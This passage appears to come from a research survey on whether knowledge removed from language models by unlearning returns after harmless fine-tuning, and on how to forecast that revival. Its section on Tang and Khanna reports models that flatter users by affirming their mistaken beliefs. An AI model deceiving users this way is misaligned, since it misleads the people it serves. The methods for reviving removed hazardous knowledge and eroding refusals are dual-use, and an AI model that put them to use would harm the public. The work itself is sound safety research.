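Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test how the relevance of retraining data affects the return of removed knowledge. For each removal task they prepared three retraining sets, none containing answers to the test questions. When the removed material was Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant set described Harry, the middle set covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant set was twenty paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. For WMDP, the most relevant set was the background text from the medical-article experiment and the middle set was general college biology. A third task used RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget 200 famous people.

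Their measure compares the model's answers with those it gave before unlearning. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer, so identical answers score 1.

The model scored 0.28 on Harry Potter trivia after unlearning with NPO. Training it on text about Harry raised the score to 0.49, text about wizards to 0.33, and filler to 0.29. On WMDP, the score after unlearning was 0.08, and the most relevant text raised it to 0.26, moderately relevant text to 0.17, and filler to 0.15. Across three tasks and three unlearning methods, the moderately relevant text always raised scores more than the filler, and the most relevant text raised them further in eight of the nine combinations. Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that the text's relevance affects how much knowledge comes back.

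The celebrity task does not fit this conclusion well. Its middle set was about car brands, which have no obvious connection to the people the model was made to forget. Yet after NPO, the car text raised the score from 0.11 to 0.26, slightly more than text about films and celebrities did. After gradient ascent, the car text was nearly as effective as the celebrity text (0.27 against 0.29). Filler lowered the score for all three methods.

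Some of the gap between ordinary text and filler may come from language rather than topic. Gradient ascent on WMDP left Zephyr barely able to write. The perplexity of its answers to harmless questions, which measures how improbable those answers are under the original model, rose from 1.4 to 108. Training on any fluent English could help repair such damage, but training on the pseudo-Latin filler probably can't. Because the filler differs from the other sets in both language and topic, the comparison can't separate their effects.

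### Unequal training and missed peaks

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, object to the way BLUR measures recovery. The three retraining sets differ in length, and BLUR tests the model after one pass through each. A longer set therefore gives the model more training steps, which alone could make that set look more dangerous.

Comparisons between datasets also depend on when recovery is tested. Recovery fluctuates during training and often peaks partway through, so a single test can measure one dataset near its peak and another well past it. In a WMDP run after NPO, recovery with the general biology text overtook recovery with the more relevant text after two steps.

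Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same number of training steps for every dataset in a task, tested the model after each step and kept the highest score. Most of the advantage of relevant text then disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, even training on Lorem Ipsum revived about as much of the removed knowledge as training on the text about Harry.

The correction is fair, but it favours a finding of no difference, because the highest of many noisy readings lies above the average even when training does nothing, and this raises the weakest dataset's result along with the others. Comparing datasets at equal steps also shows only which kind of text is more dangerous per step, whereas a developer that trains on a larger dataset takes more steps. The peak is the right measure for forecasting whether a score will cross a threshold at any point in a run.

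### Same topic against same form

Yoon and colleagues then directly compared the effects of topic and form, using TOFU's invented authors. They started with a Llama-2 model that had learned all 200 authors and made it forget ten of them. Each test question described a forgotten author, usually by place and date of birth, and asked for that author's full name.

One retraining set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won. The other asked for full names in the same format, but about authors that the model was supposed to remember. To check that the sets differed in form, they measured how similar two strings of text $s_1$ and $s_2$ are:

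$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a string. The phrases "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" are each 12 characters long and four substitutions apart, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. The phrase "a native of Oslo" means the same as "born in Oslo" but scores below 0.5 against it, because the measure ignores meaning, as the experiment requires. Averaged over all pairs of sentences, the same-form set scored 0.45 against the test material and the same-topic set scored 0.23.

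The same-form questions revived more names than the same-topic questions under all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form questions restored names within a few steps, while the same-topic questions restored none, no matter how long retraining lasted. Another method, SCRUB, trains a model away from its original answers on the forget set and toward them on the retain set. It suppressed the names fastest, but same-form training restored them completely.

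The same-topic set failed even though its questions and answers contain the forgotten names. A model could train on "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait" and still fail to name the author born there. Yoon and colleagues also used both retraining sets on a model that had never learned about the ten authors. That model never produced any of the names, so the unlearned models recovered them from their earlier training, not from the retraining data.

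The same-form questions also differ from the other set in that they concern authors in the retain set, whom the original model knew. Unlearning had badly damaged that knowledge, so retraining on those authors had a great deal to repair. After gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answers about them and the correct answers was only about 0.10. Yoon and colleagues found high gradient alignment between the same-form questions and the forgotten ones, the condition under which repairing one set also repairs the other.

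### Templates and names

Their explanation starts from how repetitive TOFU is. A typical answer reads "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. The opening words form a template that recurs across many answers, and only the name is specific to one author. Yoon and colleagues measured the model's average loss on each part of the answer and took the ratio:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\text{average loss on template words}}{\text{average loss on name words}}$$

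For example, if unlearning raised the loss to 6 on the template and to 2 on the names, the ratio would be 3. A ratio near 1 would mean that unlearning had suppressed both about equally.

In their experiments, the ratio climbed throughout unlearning. Every item in the forget set trained the model against the same opening words, so the model mostly lost the ability to begin the answer, while the names that followed were suppressed less. Training on harmless questions in the same format, with any other author's name, restored this template, and the model produced the forgotten names again. This is unblocking in the sense used earlier, because losing the template had blocked access to the names.

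This account suggests varying the wording of the questions used for unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many different ways before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the same-form retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning could then no longer act mainly on a single template, and the loss ratio settled near 1. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, same-form training no longer revived any names.

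The varied questions also improved ordinary performance. They suppressed the names in fewer steps, which left less time for damage to other knowledge, and the overlap with correct answers about retained authors rose from 0.10 to 0.41. That is still a heavy loss, but the remedy appears to make the edit better overall as well as stronger.

### How far the finding about form reaches

TOFU is close to the most favorable test for an explanation based on form, because its facts are invented, the model learned them in a short fine-tuning run, and the tested questions follow nearly the same pattern. Hazardous biology, by contrast, is scattered across papers and textbooks that have no common template. Deeb and Roger also found signs that knowledge from fine-tuning responds differently to unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. The models are also small by current standards, with at most about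 eight billion weights.

Edit distance barely distinguishes between more natural texts. When Yoon and colleagues applied it to the BLUR datasets, every similarity score fell between 0.17 and 0.23. For the Harry Potter task, Lorem Ipsum scored 0.182 and the text about wizards scored 0.177. Yoon and colleagues argue that such scores help explain the BLUR results, but differences of a few hundredths in a measure that compares individual letters are weak evidence for that.

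The layered unlearning experiments also contain evidence against the idea that data revive more knowledge when their format is closer to the test's. Qian and colleagues compared retraining on multiple-choice questions, which match the test's format, with retraining on the source texts behind them, which don't. After ordinary RMU, the source texts revived about five percentage points more on average. The comparison is confounded, because the source texts hold more information than the questions and may cover some of the tested facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some unlearning tests add substantial new information to the model in this way.

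These results are easier to reconcile if topic and form are both proxies for how much the new data use the parts of the model that the removal changed. An edit that trained on hundreds of near-identical questions mostly changed how the model handles that kind of question, so training on other questions of that kind undoes it. An edit that trained on virology papers changed how the model handles virology prose, which medical articles resemble in subject, vocabulary and style. Hu and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to unlearn WMDP from a chat-tuned version of Llama-3. Common methods failed to lower its scores, possibly because the forget set consisted of academic articles, whereas the model had been trained to answer questions.

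So a forecaster should compare the new training data with the text used for the removal (the forget set), checking both subject and format. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider that sells fine-tuning can filter uploads that mention a forbidden subject, but has no good reason to reject harmless questions that share a sentence pattern with the forget set.

### Cases with little or no revival

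Some removals have survived harmless training almost intact. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) removed a behaviour, rather than a body of knowledge, from two reasoning models of 32 billion weights, far larger than the models above. When given instructions such as to keep the user happy, the models would affirm a user's mistaken belief even though they answered correctly when asked neutrally. QwQ-32B did this on 71.1% of the test questions, and the other, a Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1, on 63.1%.

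One of their removal methods cut these rates to 1.1% and 4.9%. Tang and Khanna then trained the edited models for 100 steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions. The rates rose to 2.2% and 5.8%, or three more deceptive answers out of 273 for QwQ and one more out of 103 for the other model. Both recovery fractions are below 0.02.

The same edits failed after ten steps of training on examples of the removed behaviour, which brought deception back to 65.2% and 82.5%, the latter above its starting level. An edit can therefore be shallow and still survive harmless training. A test that retrains on removed material would have wrongly predicted that deception would return in the harmless run.

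The benign run was an easy test, though, because the removal had taught the models to answer honestly and the later data consisted of honest answers. Customer-service transcripts in which an assistant keeps agreeing with the customer would be just as benign and might well undo more of the removal.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report a similar contrast in a tiny model with about 800,000 weights. They trained it to recite a secret sentence and then edited the weights to suppress the recitation. Fifty steps of further training on background text without the secret left its probability below 0.0026, but a single step on the secret itself restored it.

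The secret was still in the model. After this kind of edit, a simple classifier that Rupa and Andy fitted to the model's activations could still distinguish memorised text from similar text that the model had never memorised. Knowledge can thus remain in a model, and be easy to recover with the right data, without returning when the model is trained on harmless data. An arbitrary secret probably shares few weights with background text, which would explain why ordinary training had little effect on it. Hazardous biology has many more connections to harmless material, so this result is a poor guide to WMDP.

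Whether a revival appears at all can also depend on the test. When Hu and colleagues retrained a model that had undergone RMU, its performance on multiple-choice questions came back easily, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences with the removed knowledge. A forecast that the knowledge would revive in that model would have been right for multiple-choice scores but wrong for sentence completion.

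More thorough unlearning also makes revival less likely. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues retrained models on parts of the forget set that left out a particular book title or the name Hermione Granger. After light unlearning, the missing words returned in more than 70% of tests, and the rate fell with longer unlearning. But more thorough unlearning usually damages the model's other abilities, which leaves more for later training to repair.

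Models that never learned the material show the clearest absence of revival. Training on the retain set alone can revive forgotten examples in image classifiers, but *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that a model retrained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50% accuracy on them. This result and the zero in the TOFU control suggest that much of the regrowth in these experiments depends on what the removal left behind. They don't show how much transfer a medical dataset would add for a subject as connected as biology.

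### Longer runs and other kinds of training

Most of these training runs were very short. Yoon and colleagues stopped at 47 steps on TOFU, Rupa and Andy at 50, and Tang and Khanna at 100. A company adapting a model to its own documents may train for thousands of steps. Continued pretraining, which resumes general training on a large body of new text, lasts far longer.

It isn't clear whether longer training revives more of the removed knowledge or less. When Hu and colleagues retrained on TOFU, recovery declined after about 40 steps, perhaps because the new material had begun to overwrite the knowledge that remained after removal. But small contributions from many documents can add up, as they do in the linear model, and a large general corpus is more likely to contain something close to the forget set in subject or form. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports recovery after training on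 general web text, which shows that broad data can be enough. A forecast for a long run should therefore use tests at several points along a similar run, since extrapolating linearly from the first fifty steps could overestimate or underestimate recovery.

The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to predict from these results. All the experiments above used supervised training, in which the model learns to predict example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A model rewarded for solving algebra problems will rarely write anything about viruses, so training would affect removed biology knowledge mainly through weights that the two subjects share. The knowledge might therefore return more slowly, but a long run could also weaken a block on it as a side effect of changing how the model reasons. Supervised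 experiments can't show which effect is larger, so a developer planning a reinforcement learning run should test directly whether it revives the knowledge.

Researchers call a similar problem in image generators *concept resurgence*. After a developer erases a concept, such as an artist's style or a type of explicit picture, fine-tuning the model on unrelated images can restore its ability to draw that concept. Many erasure methods change how the model responds to the concept's name and may leave the ability to draw it in place, so unblocking is a plausible cause here too.

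### The results side by side

The recovery figures below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Removed material | Later training data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity (NPO) | General background based on public articles | Answer grade from 1 to 5.08; originally 5.92 |
| Hu and colleagues | Memorised passages of a Harry Potter novel | General facts about the characters | Much of the exact wording returned |
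| Deeb and Roger | Dates, school subjects, WMDP | Other facts from the forget set | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining |
| Qian and colleagues | WMDP in three parts (layered RMU) | One removed part | 50% on part C after training on A; 26% on A after training on C |
| Hu, Kale and colleagues | Harry Potter trivia (NPO) | Text about Harry; about wizards; filler | Overlap from 0.28 to 0.49; 0.33; 0.29 |
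| Hu, Kale and colleagues | Facts about famous people (NPO) | Text about films and celebrities; about cars; filler | Overlap from 0.11 to 0.25; 0.26; 0.10 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Names of invented authors (50 steps of gradient ascent) | Other questions about the same authors; name questions about other authors | None; names returned within a few steps |
| Siddiqui et al. | Training examples in image classifiers | The retain set | Forgotten examples revived; retrained control stayed at 50% |
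| Tang and Khanna | Deception under pressure | The models' own honest answers | From 1.1% to 2.2%, and from 4.9% to 5.8% |
| Rupa and Andy | One memorised secret in a tiny model | Background text | Probability of the secret stayed below 0.0026 |

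## Measuring how close a future training set is to the removed skill

A developer can compare a new training set with the removed material in several ways. Comparing only the texts takes the least compute. Other methods compare how the edited model processes the texts, and those that take the most compute estimate how training on the new set would change the model's performance on the removed material. In the running example, the new training set is 40,000 clinic notes, and the roughly 1,270 WMDP biology questions can serve as the *target set*, a sample of the removed skill.

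### Comparing the texts

The simplest program lists every sequence of, say, eight words in the target set and counts the clinic notes that contain any of them. It needs no model and takes minutes. A match is worth checking, because removed material may be in data that the developer believed harmless. Finding no matches is only weak evidence that the notes are free of such material, since a note can discuss the same virus in other words.

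Edit distance, the character-by-character measure used on TOFU, is better at picking up shared sentence patterns. It compares texts in pairs, so the running example needs about 51 million comparisons, which is still feasible for short texts. But it barely distinguishes one natural text from another, as the BLUR scores showed. Yoon and colleagues also discuss measures that compare recurring templates or grammatical structure.

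Embedding distance compares texts by meaning. A separate, usually small model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in one pass. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the cosine between two embeddings measures their closeness. The developer should look at the closest notes as well as the average, because 200 notes on viral infections would hardly change the average over 40,000. An embedding may miss the shared question formats that revived names on TOFU.

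None of these measures takes the edited model into account, so they give a shallow removal and a thorough one the same score. They are also symmetric, so they could not have predicted the asymmetric revival in the layered-unlearning experiment.

### Comparing activations

Yoon and colleagues also measured closeness using the unlearned model. They ran both sets of text through it, averaged the last-token activations over each set and computed the cosine between the two averages. Under all three unlearning methods, the same-form questions were closer to the forgotten questions than the same-topic questions were, and they also revived more names.

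Comparing texts by their activations takes one forward pass through the full model per text, which is much less compute than training on them. The developer also has to choose a layer and a token position, and the choice can change the ranking. Raw activations often share a large component regardless of topic, which makes all texts look similar unless the developer subtracts it first.

After RMU, an ordinary virology note may look very different from the target set only because the edit has scrambled the activations for one of them. The average similarity could therefore be low even when the future training set is close to the removed skill.

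Even without such distortion, similar activations show only that the model processes two texts alike, not whether training on one would raise or lower the loss on the other.

### The gradient measure

Gradients address that question directly. Let $\theta$ be the edited model's weights, $L_T$ its loss on the target set and $L_B$ its loss on the benign data, with gradients $g_T$ and $g_B$. One step of plain gradient descent on the benign data, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights to

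$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_B.$$

For a small step, the target loss changes by roughly its gradient times the weight change:

$$L_T(\theta') - L_T(\theta) \approx g_T \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, g_T \cdot g_B.$$

The dot product of the two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the gradient alignment. A benign step lowers the target loss if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative.

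Suppose the target gradient has length 2, the benign gradient has length 1.5, their cosine is 0.3 and $\eta$ is 0.01. The target loss then falls by

$$0.01 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.009$$

in one step. A step on the target set itself would lower it by 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04, so the benign step is a little under a quarter as effective.

This measure can detect unblocking that a comparison of inputs would miss. In the earlier example of a single gate, the harmless and hazardous inputs were at right angles, so their similarity was zero, yet training on the harmless input restored the output for the hazardous one. If the weights before the gate produce an output of 1 for both inputs, the cosine between the two gradients is $1/(1+s^2)$, where $s$ is the gate's setting. After the removal turns the gate down to 0.1, the cosine is 0.99.

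The same example shows why the developer has to measure gradients on the edited model rather than the original. With the gate at its original setting of 1, the formula gives a cosine of 0.5. The original model also answers both inputs correctly, so its gradients are zero and so is the predicted change. Language models never reach zero loss, but their gradients also depend on the weights, which the removal has changed.

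### Why one step does not predict a hundred

Training steps are rarely all like the first, so multiplying the first step's fall of 0.009 by 100 is an unreliable way to forecast the fall over 100 steps. It would give a fall of 0.9 in the average loss per token, enough to make each correct token about 2.5 times as likely.

Gradients shrink and change direction as the model learns. If the benign gradient loses 3% of its length at each step and nothing else changes, the total fall over 100 steps is about 0.29, less than a third of the naive figure. The naive figure can also be too low, because the cosine may rise as a block weakens, making later steps revive more of the skill than early ones.

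In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report a case where gradient alignment appears only after training. They studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, and tested whether gradients could link the code to the harmful answers. They scored the link with AUC, here the probability that a random insecure example aligns better with the harmful answers than a random secure one does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.552 to 0.604 for Qwen and from 0.431 to 0.865 for Mistral. Measuring only the starting Mistral model would therefore have given no warning.

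The optimizer is another source of error. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. In a model with two weights, for example, a benign gradient of (1, 0.01) and a target gradient of (−1, 5) have a dot product of −0.95, so plain gradient descent on the benign data would raise the target loss. But Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, as if the benign gradient were (1, 1). The dot product becomes 4, and the target loss falls. A developer can avoid this mistake by taking a trial step with the real optimizer and computing the dot product of the resulting weight change and the target gradient. *LESS* (Xia et al., 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, adapts the gradient measure to Adam for the same reason.

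The target loss may also fall because training has restored an answer's phrasing rather than its facts. For example, a twelve-word answer might consist of a ten-word stock opening and a two-word name. If unlearning has left a loss of 6 on each opening word and 2 on each word of the name, the average is 5.33. Training that reduces the loss on each opening word to 0.5 lowers the average to 0.75, although the model is no better at predicting the name.

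One remedy is to compute the target loss only on the words that carry the fact. But that calculation gives the model the correct opening, and on TOFU the names came back because the model had regained the opening. A forecaster should therefore compute two alignments, one for the phrasing and one for the facts. High alignment with the phrasing alone is still a warning if the model may still hold the facts.

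### The cost of gradients and the need for a target set

A gradient has one entry for each of the model's weights. For a model with seven billion weights, a gradient stored at two bytes per entry takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing one for each of the 40,000 notes would take 560 terabytes. If the developer only wants a score for the whole dataset, a running average of the gradients is enough, and it takes only as much space as one gradient. The developer needs a separate gradient for each note to find the notes that contribute most.

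Reddy and colleagues made per-example scoring practical by compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers and computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. With a model of 0.6 billion weights, they processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The shortcut may work better for refusals, which seem to depend heavily on late layers, than for removed knowledge, because RMU changes fairly early layers, whose gradients would not be computed.

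Every comparison so far needs a target set, and a target set for a hazardous skill is itself sensitive. A developer can use WMDP questions in place of more dangerous text, but would then be measuring alignment with a proxy. It could also compute the average target gradient once and give only that to the team that screens new data, though researchers have sometimes reconstructed text from gradients. Scores computed from the weight change that removed the skill need no target text, but they don't describe the new data.

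Some measures don't use a target set. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, normally estimate how much one training example affects the loss on another, with a correction for the curvature of the loss. TracIn, a simpler method from 2020, adds up gradient dot products at several points during training. Comparing an example with itself this way gives a *self-influence* score, which is high for unusual examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a filter that first drops examples with a very low or very high loss, then keeps those whose gradient size is closest to the median. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training stayed between 2.7% and 6.0% across three filter settings. Gradient size indicates how far an example will move the model, but not whether it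 will move it toward hazardous biology.

### A kernel account of relearning

A *kernel* generalises the gradient dot product. It measures how strongly an update on one training text would shift each of the model's possible outputs for any other text. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) use it in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* to describe how a trained behaviour strengthens or decays, and they apply the result to unlearning.

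The one-token version contains most of the idea. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives an answer containing the removed knowledge. After a small training step, it changes by about

$$\Delta q \approx \eta\, q(1-q)\,(r - o)^{\top} K\,(p - \pi).$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of answers in the training data and $\pi$ is the model's distribution, so $p - \pi$ is the error that training corrects. The kernel $K$ determines how that correction affects the test question. The vector $r$ describes the answers the model would give if it revealed the knowledge, and $o$ describes its other answers. The difference $r - o$ isolates the part of the correction that favours revealing answers.

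The factor $q(1-q)$ is another reason to distrust straight-line extrapolation. It is about 0.01 when the model gives the removed answer 1% of the time and 0.25 when it does so half the time, so the same push raises the probability about 25 times as fast in the second case. The loss, by contrast, can fall from 6.9 to 4.6 while $q$ rises only from 0.1% to 1%, a change few accuracy tests would register. A developer who watches only accuracy may see no change for many steps and then a rapid rise.

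Huang and colleagues split the formula into two forces. The *driving force* comes from the new data, $p$, and favours regrowth when they are more strongly coupled to the revealing answers than to the others, even if they contain none of the removed text. The *rebound force* comes from $\pi$ and pushes against the model's current behaviour, more strongly when its answers are concentrated on a few outputs. A removal should therefore last longer if it trained the model to give varied replies rather than one stock reply.

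They tested the second prediction on safety training. They used data ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles to teach models to refuse, then trained the models on a general instruction dataset. Starting from the same level of safety, the models taught with narrower data lost their refusals faster. In another experiment, models with matching safety scores relearned safe behaviour faster if their original safety training had lasted longer. Models with the same test score after a skill is removed may likewise differ in how quickly the skill returns.

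These are checks on the theory's qualitative predictions. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly, because the distributions and the kernel are too large to compute for a language model. They limit their account of unlearning to methods that change token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, followed by ordinary supervised training. It does not cover methods that alter activations, such as RMU. They also limit it to knowledge the model gained in fine-tuning, because the theory assumes a fairly stable kernel and pretraining changes the kernel too much. The removal of hazardous biology from Zephyr with RMU falls outside both limits.

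### Earlier work on task similarity

Researchers were predicting transfer between tasks well before anyone asked about removed skills. In *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir and colleagues studied 26 visual tasks, such as estimating depth or detecting edges in photographs of rooms. For each pair, they trained a small network to solve one task using the internal features of a network trained on the other. The results showed which tasks made good starting points for which others. Choosing starting points this way let them solve a set of ten tasks with about a third of the labelled data and nearly the same accuracy. The approach was reliable because it measured transfer directly, but this required thousands of training runs.

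*Task2Vec* (2019), by Achille and colleagues, replaced the trials with an embedding of each task. They passed a task's data through a fixed network and recorded the average squared gradient for each group of weights, which shows how much the task depends on them. Distances between these embeddings predicted which pretrained network would suit a new image-classification task, and the chosen network usually performed close to the best available. But squaring discards the gradient's sign, so two datasets that push the same weights in opposite directions can have the same embedding, even if one would revive a removed skill and the other would suppress it further.

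Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, applied the idea to language. They measured transfer among 33 tasks in text classification, question answering and word labelling, then used task embeddings to rank which source tasks were likely to improve each target task. Helpful sources tended to rank highly, but the amount of data and the difficulty of the task also affected transfer. Some helpful sources looked unrelated to the target. For instance, training on part-of-speech tagging helped with a reading test that required counting and arithmetic.

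All three projects predicted how much training on an earlier task would help a model that then trained on the target task. In a regrowth forecast, the model never trains on the target again. The older scores are therefore most relevant to transfer, the part of regrowth that would also appear in a control model that never learned the skill. They don't measure knowledge left behind by a removal.

### Harmless data that erode refusals

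The closest working precedents come from safety training. Developers noticed that ordinary instruction data could make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and researchers tried to identify the responsible examples before training. This loss of refusals resembles unblocking, because in both cases harmless training undoes a learned restraint. It is less like repair, which restores knowledge, or transfer, which builds it.

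He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored examples in two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, by how similar their activations or gradients were to those of a few harmful answers. To test the scores, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. With Alpaca, the rate was 13% after training on random examples, 71% after training on those with the highest activation scores, and 66.5% after training on those with the highest gradient scores. With Dolly, the corresponding rates were 8.2%, 31.8% and 53.3%. Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics problems, which a content filter would be unlikely to flag.

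The gradient score failed when it used only harmful answers. On Dolly, the examples it ranked as most dangerous produced a compliance rate of 4.9%, while those it ranked as safest produced 47.9%. He et al. corrected this by also measuring each example's alignment with safe replies to the same requests and subtracting it from the score. The rates then became 53.3% for the examples ranked most dangerous and 17.5% for those ranked safest. Subtraction probably helps because harmful and safe replies to the same request share features such as topic and language, so the difference isolates whether the model complies.

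A similar subtraction could help with removed knowledge. The developer would compute one gradient for the correct answers to the target questions and another for plausible wrong answers to the same questions. From the one-step formula, the correct answer's lead over the wrong one grows by about

$$\eta\, g_B \cdot (g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}).$$

If a benign training step lowers the loss on correct answers by 0.009 and on wrong answers by 0.008, the lead of correct answers over wrong ones grows by only 0.001, and most of the apparent regrowth is the model answering fluently again. The difference between the two losses is also closer to what a multiple-choice test measures.

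Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Benign Samples Matter!* that training on outlying examples can also erode refusals. They found these examples through self-influence, without using any harmful reference answers.

More recent results cast doubt on whether such rankings can identify safe training data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that the method from He and colleagues ranked as safest. Compliance with harmful requests rose to between 52% and 55%, from 6% in one version and zero in the other two. Random examples raised it to between 63% and 83%. The score therefore predicted how severe the damage would be, but not whether it would occur. The examples that the outlier method ranked safest did more damage than random ones in one of the three versions. For Llama-2, He and colleagues had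 found that the safest-ranked Alpaca examples led to a rate of only 3.8%, so a developer can't assume that a score tested on one model will mean the same on another.

A provider might still use such a score to clean a dataset. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a large instruction dataset whose gradients aligned best with unsafe answers. When they trained a small Qwen model on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37%. When they instead used a language model to select the same number of examples by content, the rate fell only to 47.3%. For a Llama model, the rate fell from 38% to 30% when they removed 20% of the data, but rose again to 39% when they removed 40%.

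The gradients for all these models came from one small Qwen model, which seems to conflict with the need to measure the edited model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the signal for general loss of safety is shared between models, while more indirect links depend on the particular model and its state. In the insecure-code experiment, scoring Mistral's harmful answers with the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients reduced the AUC from 0.604 to 0.247, well below chance. Removing a skill changes one checkpoint in a specific way, so regrowth probably depends on the particular model too, as the indirect links do.

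### Projecting data onto a trait

Another approach summarises a behaviour as one direction in the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to suppress it. The *persona vector* is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, a definition the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), such vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

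To score a training example before any training, one compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway:

$$\text{shift} = \left(h_{\text{data}} - h_{\text{model}}\right) \cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the average activation over an answer and $v$ is the trait direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because an example that matches what the model already does will teach it little. The score needs forward passes but no gradients.

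In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to compliance with harmful requests. Their direction runs from refusals to harmful answers, at the layer where the two separate best. To save computation, they use the activation at the end of the prompt instead of the model's own answer. They removed the top-scoring fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The trained model complied with 32.5% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 61.75% without filtering and 52% with the gradient method from He and colleagues. The original model complied with 11%, so much of the increase in compliance remained even with the better filter. In addition to ranking which examples to drop first, a forecaster needs to know whether training on the rest will push the model past the threshold.

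*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to a true forecast, with a benchmark of 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. For each combination, a forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will cause a statistically significant increase in the behaviour. The forecaster it tested did well above chance without access to the model in question. The format would also suit removed capabilities if forecasters predicted a rise in the WMDP score instead.

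*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that claims about which data cause misbehaviour often neglect simple training settings such as the learning rate. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of a model's traits remains valid after fine-tuning, which matters for any direction measured only once, before a long training run.

### Behaviour and ability

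All these methods predict changes in what a model is inclined to do, and its abilities may respond differently to the same training. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA weakened refusals much less than training the whole network did. After 100 Alpaca examples, one model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests under LoRA and 75.4% under full training. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite pattern for removed knowledge, with LoRA reviving forgotten names faster and more completely than full training. The two groups used different data and settings, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a forecaster who concluded from the refusal results that LoRA is safer could be badly wrong about whether removed knowledge will return.

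Reddy and colleagues did test an ability while tuning their method. They measured how closely the gradient of each problem in a mathematics test matched those of the training data, then checked which problems the model newly solved after training. The AUC was 0.684, meaning that a newly solved problem ranked above one that was not newly solved about two times in three. The test did not involve a removed skill. The return of a removed skill could be easier to predict, because part of the knowledge may still be in the weights, or harder, because the removal has distorted the gradients that the measure relies on.

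## Signs of fragility in the edited model itself

Publishers of open weights cannot compare the removed material with future training data, but they do have the model from before and after the removal. Several research groups have tried to use these two versions and a little sample text to estimate how well a removal will last. Some of their training-free predictors measure how much the weights changed, or which ones changed. Others check the activations for the removed knowledge.

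### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui et al. studied small image classifiers, which take a few hours to retrain from scratch, so they could compare each edited network with one that had never learned the material. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, then made it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network recognises most ordinary aeroplanes even without training on them. A network retrained without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly.

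Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%. Siddiqui et al. then trained the edited networks on the retain set alone. With SCRUB and some other methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network, which served as the never-learned control, stayed near 50% after the same training, so almost all of the rise was revival.

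The revival was a little weaker when new pictures of the same kind replaced the retain set. That agrees with Stone and Jupp's result that relearning old associations restores more than learning new ones. A common privacy test, which uses a network's loss to infer whether a picture was in its training data, did no better than chance on the SCRUB network, so it did not reveal that the capability could return.

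The distance between the original and edited weights was more informative. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the two sets of weights, the distance is

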